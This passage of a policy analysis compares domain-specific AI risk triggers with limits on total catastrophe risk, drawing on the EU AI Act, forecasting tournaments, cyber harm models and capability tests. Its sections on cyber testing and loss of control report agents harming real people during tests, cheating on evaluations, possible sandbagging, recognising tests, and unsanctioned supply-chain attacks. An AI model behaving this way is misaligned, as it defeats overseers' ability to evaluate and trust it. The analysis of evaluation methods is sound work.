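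Mehta considers gaming the most important structural weakness. Banks have lowered their risk-weighted assets by choosing favourable assumptions, and Basel's regulators responded by limiting how far a bank's own figure can fall below a standard calculation. Mehta proposes that AI companies publish both their own score and a standard one, so that any gap is visible. He also anticipates the criticism that his metrics are "estimates layered on estimates", and answers that pilot exercises should test them before anyone relies on them.

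A risk budget starts from a permitted total and divides it. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define an AI system's risk as its expected harm. They set a maximum for each of three components (data, hardware, and models and algorithms), and the total budget is the sum of the three. The proposal applies to running a deployed system. Its budgets show which component the risk comes from, but they don't distinguish a biological attack from a cyberattack.

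Still, the mathematics would apply equally well to domains, but with a drawback. Banerjee and Raju require each component to stay within its own budget, so a system that exceeds one budget is out of bounds even if its total is well below the overall maximum, as happened with Model B. Fixed shares cap the total but keep the reversal. A pooled limit, like the one for rocket launches, removes the reversal but lets one hazard use up the whole allowance.

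Koessler and colleagues' procedure ties decisions less directly to the risk estimate than either of these proposals does. A bad estimate may put a capability threshold in the wrong place, but experts can correct the threshold before any model reaches it. In Mehta's scheme, a bad score directly changes the controls on a model.

### Who has to judge the overall risk

The practice of judging total risk is well established in other fields but barely exists for frontier AI. Ziosi and colleagues compared established practice with frontier AI practice at each stage of risk management. Established methods include a weighted sum of all the risks and more complex calculations that account for links between them. Another method, the principle "globally at least equivalent", lets an organisation accept one risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. This principle could justify releasing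 Model B, whose low risks in three domains offset its high risk in one.

Ziosi and colleagues call the acceptance of overall risk "underdeveloped" for frontier AI. Companies' frameworks mostly judge one risk at a time, and they often omit how to combine risks or leave it implicit. Hardly any research examines whether the older methods would carry over to AI. Some AI risks are much easier to quantify than others, combining them loses information, and harms such as deaths and rights violations may seem impossible to put on one scale. Ziosi and colleagues also find no clear answer to whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Model B fails if one such risk is enough, but if only the sum matters, it passes and Model A may fail.

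They are wary of single scores, which can hide uncertainty and suggest more precision than the evidence supports, particularly in comparisons across domains. But they also report that risk management standards call for comparable scales and do not require a single value. A developer could follow that advice by giving a range of expected deaths for each domain, without giving one figure for the probability of catastrophe.

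Article 9(5) of the AI Act, in the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires "high-risk" systems, a category based largely on a system's purpose, to have acceptable risk both overall and for each hazard. A company therefore cannot defend a system merely by showing that the risk from each hazard is acceptable. However, the article does not say how to combine the hazards, and it covers only risks that the company can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users technical information. It also requires testing against "probabilistic thresholds" that the company has set in advance, but these must suit the system's intended purpose and need not concern the probability of a catastrophe.

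The Commission's original proposal contained the same pair of tests, and *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called that approach unworkable. It recommended letting companies weigh reasonableness, costs and benefits, with more guidance from regulators. The final text softened the duty to reduce risks from "as far as possible" to as far as is technically feasible, but it kept both tests.

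General-purpose models fall under other articles and the voluntary Code of Practice. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) has developers identify each systemic risk, write scenarios for it and analyse it separately. Markus Anderljung, one of Koessler's co-authors, was a vice-chair of a group that drafted the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* summarises the Code's fourth commitment as determining whether "the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", which could mean each risk separately or all of them together.

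The Code's more detailed provisions appear to require developers to judge both each risk and the overall risk. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes a template that developers can adapt into their own frameworks. In the August version, METR (2025) has the developer decide whether each risk "and overall systemic risk" is acceptable. In the November version, METR (2025) says that the template draws primarily on the Code's safety chapter and may not comply fully. On this evidence, developers of general-purpose models who sign the Code must make much the same two judgements that Article 9(5) requires of makers of high-risk systems.

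A developer can answer the question about overall risk without giving a single number. Ziosi and colleagues note that the Code accepts estimates as scores, matrices or probability distributions, in words or figures. It also requires a safety margin for uncertainty, which companies often fail to include. A developer could rate loss of control as "moderate" and give its cyber risk as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros. Nobody could add these estimates together, so the developer would have to explain in prose why the combined risk is acceptable, and the EU's AI Office would have no total to check the explanation against.

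## Can the total probability of catastrophe be estimated?

Of the four reasons for separate triggers, only the argument that total risk is too hard to estimate counts against a limit on the total. Published estimates of the total, some from forecasting tournaments and some from company executives, vary by more than a factor of ten. But anyone who uses this disagreement to defend separate triggers also has to show that estimates for a single domain are better.

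### The argument against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They say a government that restricts people must be able to explain why, and that nobody can explain these numbers. They accept forecasting as an academic exercise and that forecasts may help companies make private decisions. Their argument therefore applies more to a legal cap on total risk than to a developer that uses its own estimates to choose its capability thresholds.

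Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. One is to count past cases. Insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Extinction from AI has no good reference class. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass casualties, but none of these helps to predict whether anyone will build AI that far exceeds human abilities, or lose control of it. They accept that no reference class is perfect and that the difference is one of degree.

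A forecaster can also reason from a reliable theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can extrapolate to large impacts that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No comparable theory exists for predicting how AI technology will progress or how people will govern it.

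Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can only ask people to trust their track record. Narayanan and Kapoor think this fails too, because predicting elections well doesn't show skill at predicting AI catastrophes, and nobody can wait until 2100 to check the forecasts. They add that the usual scoring rules barely penalise forecasters who exaggerate rare dangers.

They support this last point with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below a floor, ε, of 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred. Averaged over all events, the gap between their scores is on the order of ε² under the logarithmic rule (which scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened) and ε³ under the Brier rule (which uses the squared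 error). Luck makes the scores vary far more than that, so showing which forecaster is better would take about 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million, under the logarithmic rule and about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, under the Brier rule.

These numbers are so large partly because the imagined test consists mostly of ordinary events. If someone instead gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none of them would happen. If 1% were right, none would happen only about 5% of the time, so a few hundred rare events could show that the estimates were too high. But the result would only matter here if those events resembled an AI catastrophe, which brings back the problem of the missing reference class.

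Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and in AI safety circles a high estimate can signal commitment to the cause. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster is safer guessing high. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict others' freedom. That may be a fair rule for a political argument, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

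### The forecasters' reply

Forecasters have replied that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and they expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk. Both positions depend on a view about probabilities, and people understand words like "negligible" very differently. One reader commented on their essay that if the risk is so uncertain, policies should also work if it turns out to be high.

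Another reply is that a changing estimate is useful even when no single figure is reliable. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% by February 11. Russia invaded on February 24. Until then, commentators argued confidently on both sides. Numbers can also help people see why they disagree. One person might put the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million and another at 10%. If an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day, the first might raise their estimate to one in a thousand, while the second might barely change theirs because they had expected something of the kind.

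These are good reasons to express beliefs as numbers, but a legal cap needs competent people working separately to reach estimates on the same side of the limit, at least most of the time. The Ukraine question also had many precedents, and events settled it within months.

A cap would also have to specify which precautions the estimate assumes. Another reader of the essay pointed out that an estimate of asteroid risk can leave out attempts to deflect the asteroid, which gives a clear baseline. AI has no such baseline, because developers try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful.

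### How far the published totals differ

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were experts in various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They estimated the total risk to humanity from all causes, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics, as well as the risk from individual causes. The Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) gives the totals, and the table adds the median estimates for two causes of extinction. In those two rows, the experts are specialists in that cause. A catastrophe here means an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

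| Probability by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

Estimates also varied widely within each group. Narayanan and Kapoor report that a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. These experts had spent months trying to persuade one another, and the Institute had paid for persuasive arguments, but it found that few of them changed their minds.

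Suppose a rule capped the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 per year. The median AI expert's 3% chance of extinction, spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, comes to almost 4 in 10,000 per year, which would exceed the cap even before counting other catastrophes. The median superforecaster's 0.38% comes to about 1 in 20,000 per year, or half the cap. A regulator would have to decide which estimate to use before it could judge whether the industry was complying.

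The total should not exceed the sum of the parts, and this can be checked because the same people estimated both. The median superforecaster gave 0.38% for extinction from AI, 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.01% for engineered pathogens. These add up to about 0.46%, less than half of the 1% total. For catastrophe, the medians were 4% for nuclear weapons, 2.13% for AI and 1.8% for biological causes, which add up to about 7.9%, compared with a total of 9%.

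The difference could be the probability forecasters assigned to causes these questions didn't cover. It could also come from using medians, which don't have to add up the way one person's estimates should. Suppose each of three forecasters gives a different cause a 3% probability and the other two 0%. The median for each cause is then 0%, but the median total is 3%. The published medians therefore can't show whether individual forecasters were inconsistent.

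Other results suggest that temperament and wording influenced the estimates. The Institute found that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological risks and nuclear war. A common factor such as international conflict might explain part of this, as might a general tendency to see the world as dangerous. The effective altruism movement takes extinction risks very seriously, and 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million when the questions used odds instead of percentages. An employee of the Institute said the size of this effect had surprised the team, but thought it was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, who were more used to such questions.

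Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also given an overall figure. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), he said in 2025 that there was a 1 in 4 chance that the future of AI would go "really, really badly". Elon Musk, who runs xAI, warned in 2023 of "civilization destruction", without a number in AP's account. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared the attempt to build superintelligence to Russian roulette, which would mean a one in six chance if taken literally. Amodei's figure can't be compared with the tournament's results because he gave no time period and didn't define a bad outcome. It is still an estimate of the total risk, on which Anthropic's own framework sets no limit.

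Asking more people doesn't necessarily improve the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Impacts survey, a large poll of AI researchers, drew criticism because the researchers who answered may not have been typical of those invited. If most forecasters share a bias, averaging their answers preserves it.

### Forecasters underestimated AI progress

By 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI had advanced much faster than participants expected. On four questions about AI's results on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given what actually happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters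 had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

The forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

Narayanan and Kapoor advised anyone who put stock in these estimates to prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research had found that forecasting experts outperform specialists. The tournament results weaken that advice. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on the questions settled so far, and the superforecasters did worse on AI progress, which they underestimated. This doesn't prove that they also underestimated the danger, because faster progress could also improve defences, but it casts doubt on the assumption that errors about AI are mostly exaggerations.

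The Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their views on long-term risk. The median forecast was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation, but not clearly more accurate than a simple algorithm that assumed current trends would continue. Such an algorithm can't be used for a danger with no past trend.

### Does the objection apply only to totals?

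In the tournament, experts and superforecasters disagreed about as much over single causes as over the total. The median expert's estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause was six times the median superforecaster's. The ratio was about eight for extinction from AI and about seven for extinction from nuclear war.

Combining the domain risks would add only limited error. The total lies between the largest domain risk and the sum of them all, and with four domains those bounds differ by at most a factor of four. By comparison, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for AI extinction alone spanned a factor of 48. Regulators with good probabilities for each domain would have a usable total for the dangers on their list.

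If there are no good probabilities for each domain, then domain triggers don't rest on an estimate of risk either. They can still be justified, because a trigger can mark a clear change in what models can do even if nobody knows how much risk the change brings. But this doesn't support the claim that a model below the trigger poses an acceptable risk, because that claim needs some idea of the probability of harm.

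Since 2024, researchers have increasingly tried to replace polls with explicit risk models. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, take inspiration from the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its engineers broke down a catastrophic reactor failure into smaller failures, assigned a probability to each, and combined the probabilities. This partly makes up for the missing reference class, because an event that has never happened may consist of steps that have happened often. But the method assumes that engineers can list the ways a system may fail, and Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, do not think this is true of general-purpose AI. They also find no consensus on the best methods, even though the EU's Code of Practice requires "state of the art" ones. One adaptation they describe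 gives bands of risk, with the assumptions written down, instead of a single probability.

### A calculation for cyberattack

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply such a model to individual domains. They want to put different companies' thresholds on a common scale. For misuse, they multiply three quantities for each type of attack:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

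Anterola and colleagues begin with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate draws on a survey of British businesses, a survey of American individuals, and global spending on security. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound because victims don't report most crimes.

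Next they divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack. For each type, they estimate how many extra attempts AI would cause and how often those would succeed if a company gave the public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The table shows four of the ten.

| Type of attack | Attempts a year without AI | Harm per success | Extra attempts due to AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Extra harm a year |
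|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 80 million | $10,000 | 20% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | $250,000 | 15% | 20% | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 50,000 | $4 million | 10% | 60% | $12 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | $3 billion | 2% | 0.2% | about $7 million |

For phishing, 20% of 80 million is 16 million extra attempts. At a success rate of 12%, 1.92 million of them succeed, costing $10,000 each. The ten types together add up to $67.9 billion a year, and 73% of that comes from common crimes that need little skill.

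Anterola and colleagues call the result illustrative, and its inputs are weak. They chose the numbers for the ten types so that the baselines would add up to $500 billion, and most of the other inputs are their own judgements. The extra harm would be between $13.6 billion and $135.8 billion, depending on where the true baseline falls in its range. The model also leaves out the help AI gives defenders. If defenders used AI to prevent half of the extra harm from common crimes, the total would fall to $43.1 billion.

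The method can also understate the harm because it counts only extra attacks and leaves out any help AI gives to attacks that would have happened anyway. If AI raised the success rate of the existing 80 million phishing attempts from 10% to 12%, that alone would add $16 billion.

The method is unsettled. For example, Anterola and colleagues use a 60% success rate for attacks on large companies because Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in 6 out of 10 runs. But when they multiply the chances of success at each stage of an attack, they get 8.4%, about a seventh as much. They don't resolve the discrepancy. Using the lower figure would reduce the total from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion, a fairly small change because common crimes make up most of the total.

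Expected harm also differs from the probability of a catastrophe, but the model's inputs imply such a probability. Only two types of attack, disruption of critical infrastructure and strategic attacks on a whole country, cost more than $1 billion per success on average. The extra attempts in these two types would succeed about 0.0026 times a year, or roughly once in 380 years. But the same inputs imply about seven successful attacks of these two types every year without AI, at $3 billion or $10 billion each. The once-in-380-years estimate deserves little trust until someone checks the figure of seven a year against good records of past attacks.

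Still, an imprecise estimate can support a decision if it falls far enough from the limit. Anterola and colleagues compare their results with $1 billion a year, an amount taken from California's law, which applies it to a single incident. Their estimate for public access exceeds $1 billion across the whole range of baselines, and this is the only finding they state firmly. Their estimate for access limited to approved customers is between $0.06 billion and $0.63 billion, below the limit, but it depends on how well a company can keep criminals out, which they had no measurements of.

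### Why biology and AI research have no figure

Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for biological weapons but don't produce a number. They divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. Under this formula, an AI model that is excellent at planning may not add much risk. If attackers already succeed at the planning stage half the time, even perfect advice can only double their overall chance. If they succeed at formulating the agent 1% of the time, help at that stage could increase their overall chance up to a hundredfold. Some stages also have alternative routes, such as several ways to obtain a pathogen, and a calculation that treats them as one route will underestimate the risk.

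Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that nobody has observed any of the three quantities. Researchers can correct a cyber estimate by comparing it with incident records. For biology, they can ask experts how likely a hypothetical attacker would be to get past each stage, but they have no attacks to check the answers against. Anterola and colleagues therefore describe a threshold that would apply once such expert estimates exist. It might require stronger safeguards if a model probably doubled attackers' chance of success by helping with the physical and hands-on stages.

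The Forecasting Research Institute has asked a panel of experts and skilled forecasters to predict the biological risk from AI chatbots and similar models. Their forecasts could supply some of the missing numbers, but they are subjective and concern rare events, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about track records applies to them as it does to forecasts of extinction.

Anterola and colleagues consider it infeasible to estimate the harm from automated AI research because it is unprecedented and could worsen many dangers at once. Instead, they propose a trigger for a model that makes AI progress at least five times as fast as the past trend for at least three months. They measure progress with an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's models had gained about 16 points a year on this index, then about 44 a year in the run-up to Mythos Preview. That is 2.7 times the trend, so Mythos Preview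 did not meet the trigger.

### What remains of the objection

The strongest reason to distrust a total probability is that nobody can list everything that might go wrong. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this problem from the more familiar one of not knowing how likely a known event is. Drug regulators may not know how often a new medicine damages the liver, but they know what liver damage is. AI, by contrast, may cause events that nobody has imagined.

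Carpenter and colleagues propose that teams of writers regularly invent detailed catastrophes and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. They base the idea on an American programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. In one of its scenarios, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and the programme specifies the street corner, the wind and the amount of explosive. The writers and underwriters would work independently of each other and study several kinds of risk in parallel. Over time, the process would cover more events that nobody had previously imagined, and its estimates would be better than those based only on past disasters. Detailed scenarios could also reduce some fears by showing underwriters how many things would have to go wrong. Carpenter and colleagues do not claim that the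 process would ever find every possible catastrophe.

Dangers missed in the risk assessment would matter more for an estimate of total risk than for a limit on one domain, such as biology, which isn't meant to cover dangers outside it.

Errors in separate estimates often partly cancel when the estimates are added, but not if the errors have the same source. Suppose an analyst gives each of four domains a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and all four estimates assume slow AI progress. If progress is faster and the true chance in each domain is 0.3%, the sum is 1.2% instead of 0.4%. Forecasters in the tournament underestimated AI progress in this way. The same mistake would also affect separate triggers if the experts in every domain relied on the same forecast, but each trigger responds to tests of actual models, which can reveal the mistake sooner.

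False precision is easier to fix. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that experts turn vague fears into exact-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. When Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist because she put the chance of disaster at only 15%, which bewildered experts. Giving a range and stating the assumptions would help, as would acting only on conclusions that hold across the whole range.

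### What it costs to have no total

Anterola and colleagues' proposals show how much harm a trigger can allow when nothing limits the total. Their lowest cyber trigger requires extra safeguards once a model can sometimes complete a simulated network attack. But a model that never completes the attack could still help with phishing and fraud. They calculate that public access to such a model would cause about $49.9 billion of extra harm a year, about fifty times their $1 billion benchmark. They say the trigger doesn't depend on the harm figures, since it marks the point at which models gain a new ability. That is a sensible reason to choose it, but it doesn't show that the harm below it is acceptable.

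Nobody can tell which of the cyber, biological and AI research triggers is the strictest, because they use different measures. The cyber calculation is in dollars, the proposed biological one would be in casualties and has no figures yet, and the trigger for AI research is based on the speed of progress.

A regulator could still add up the estimated harm from the scenarios that researchers have modelled and treat the result as a minimum. This would leave out dangers they haven't modelled, so it could never show that the overall risk was acceptable. But if it clearly exceeded the limit, the regulator could conclude that the risk was too high without knowing about the other dangers.

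## Are tests within one domain easier, and what do they leave out?

The argument that tests are easier within one domain is strong for cyberattacks, where government testers now simulate whole attacks. It is much weaker for biological weapons, automated AI research and loss of control. In every domain, estimating a probability of harm from a test result requires several untested assumptions.

### Cyberattack

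The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, which include exploring the network, stealing credentials and moving between machines. AISI estimates a person would need 20 hours for the attack. A model may use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes.

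Figures from Anterola and colleagues and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* show that models improved quickly on this test. GPT-4o had only a tenth of the usual token budget.

| Model | Release | Average steps completed (of 32) | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
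| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Anterola and colleagues take a result of 2 in 10 for GPT-5.5 from OpenAI's own report and calculate that it is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Scores also depend on the token budget. Performance improved by up to 59% when testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. A developer could therefore get a low score by setting a small budget, so Anterola and colleagues would have the trigger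 specify both the budget and the number of attempts.

AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. Building it took five months, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI announced the result on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The testers told each model to take control of the part of the network that held the company's research, but gave no hints about how to reach it.

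Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault cut its twelfth short. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, at the 95% confidence level, a true success rate above about 73% under the same conditions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's runs had a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours.

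Some conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. Some Windows protections were off for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach the protected internal systems directly, although AISI had meant them to break into outward-facing machines first. On the other hand, the models might have done better with a bigger budget, better tools or a human guiding them, and AISI describes its findings as a lower bound.

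The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation. But it also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Another evaluator, Irregular, reached a more cautious conclusion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". AISI also describes Zero Energy as hardened, so the two evaluators evidently use the word for different levels of protection. That matters because OpenAI's highest cyber trigger refers to "hardened targets" without defining them.

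Realistic cyber tests are also hard to run safely. In one evaluation, AISI gave AI agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents used it to act against real people. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had resumed most of its evaluations by October. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which was safer but less like a real attack. Agents may also find ways around the task. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

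### Biological weapons

Anterola and colleagues looked for a biological test as good as The Last Ones that models had not already mastered, that other groups had validated, and that covered an attack from start to finish. No existing test meets all three conditions.

The written tests mostly cover planning and design. Models already score near the maximum on one set of long planning questions. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, experts score about 22%, and GPT-5.5 scored about 52% in April 2026. There is no agreed test for the physical stages of an attack, where Anterola and colleagues think most attackers would fail.

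Anthropic runs uplift trials that cover more of the process, but nobody outside the company can repeat them. People who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. For Claude Opus 4.5 the figure was 1.97, just below the twofold uplift Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Its assessors judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. Anthropic published no margins of error and the samples were small, so all of these differences could be due to chance. Opus 4.6 may also have detected the trial and performed below its ability.

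Hong and colleagues published a more rigorous test in February 2026, a randomised trial in which 153 novices did laboratory work with or without AI models. On the main endpoint, 5.2% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without. These percentages fit four successes among 77 people and five among 76. With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it, so the result is compatible with AI doubling a novice's chance of success or more than halving it.

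The trial also used models from mid-2025. The best score on the virology test rose from about 41% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 52% for GPT-5.5, and no model released before 2026 completed The Last Ones. Researchers have since connected AI agents to smart glasses and robots that help people in the laboratory, which could weaken the barriers the novices faced. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Recruiting novices, supervising them for weeks and analysing the results takes so long that developers will have replaced the models by the time any such trial is published.

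Even so, the trial is a useful check on the written tests. Models from mid-2025 already beat experts on the virology questions but gave novices no detectable advantage in the lab, so a trigger based on the written scores would have fired when one based on the trial would not have.

### Automated AI research

Most of the evidence about how far AI can automate AI research comes from the companies doing the research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, and noted that it had used its own models to make these ratings. The same month, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" by its own measurements. The two companies use different definitions, and outsiders cannot inspect the work behind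 either claim.

For this domain, Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger of a fivefold acceleration in AI progress lasting three months. This avoids part of the problem because outsiders can calculate progress from published test scores. But the scores don't show why progress sped up. A company could produce the same jump by spending far more on computing power, without AI systems helping with the research. And because fast progress must last three months to count, the trigger can only fire once the acceleration is well under way.

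### Loss of control

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that dangers from autonomous behaviour "lack established assessment frameworks". One difficulty is that a test for loss of control measures how a model tends to behave, whereas a cyber test measures what it is able to do, and a model can behave differently if it detects the test.

Recognising a test may not be very hard for a model. In April 2026, AISI placed an open-source agent in a closed environment on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses models that reason about how testers will grade them, and warns that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

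Passing a test can be much weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can recognise the test. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would act against its developer if it had a real opportunity. If the test catches such a model 90% of the time and harmless models always pass, a pass lowers the tester's estimate to about 1%. But if a dangerous model would recognise the test 80% of the time and behave well whenever it did, the test would catch it only 18% of the time, and a pass would lower the estimate only to about 8%.

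Failures are much more informative than clean results. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. (In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the target will later install.) The Next Web's report that month, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are good reason to worry, whether or not the model suspected a test. A red line or a trigger for loss of control can therefore rely on failures, but a developer can offer little reassurance with a clean record.

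### From a test result to a probability of harm

Zero Energy shows how a test can become almost conclusive while the risk stays uncertain. Suppose 1,000 criminal groups a year would like to use a model like GPT-6.2 Astra against a well-protected company. Suppose 5% of them can get a version without working safeguards, 20% of those can get a first foothold in the company's network, and 10% of those can avoid the people watching it. If the model then always succeeds, the result is one successful attack a year:

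1,000 × 5% × 20% × 10% × 100% = 1

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If each of the three middle percentages could be three times higher or lower, the answer would lie anywhere between about 0.04 and 27 attacks a year. AISI's test supplies only the last factor, so more runs would make that factor more precise without narrowing the range. The calculation also leaves out the damage each attack would do.

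Some of the missing factors can be tested. AISI plans to start the next version of Zero Energy from two positions, one inside the network and one outside, which would show how often a model can break in by itself. It has also announced simulations with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. But no simulation can show how many groups will attempt an attack, or how many of them can get past a company's safeguards.

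In the other domains, even more is missing:

| Domain | Best available test | Who runs it | Main things it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Complete attack on a simulated network | AISI | Live defenders, number of attempts, damage |
| Biological weapons | Laboratory trial with novices | Outside researchers | Later stages of an attack, number of attempts, casualties |
| Automated AI research | Share of research that AI leads | Developers | Whether faster research leads to harm |
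| Loss of control | Simulated opportunities to break rules | Developers and AISI | Behaviour when the model suspects no test, damage |

A danger can be easier to test for without its risk being better known. Cyber risk is the best known of the four, mainly because people keep records of past attacks. Even with a perfect test for biological weapons, we would still have to guess the number of attempts and casualties. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that risk modelling has to go beyond isolated measures of what a model can do and trace how harm would arise in society.

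OpenAI's cyber triggers name things that a model can do, which makes them easier to test. Google DeepMind's trigger is closer to the risk because it requires enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". But the tests don't measure how much harm a model's capabilities would add, so the company has to estimate it. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model can therefore cross OpenAI's lower cyber trigger without crossing Google DeepMind's.

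### What developers leave off their lists

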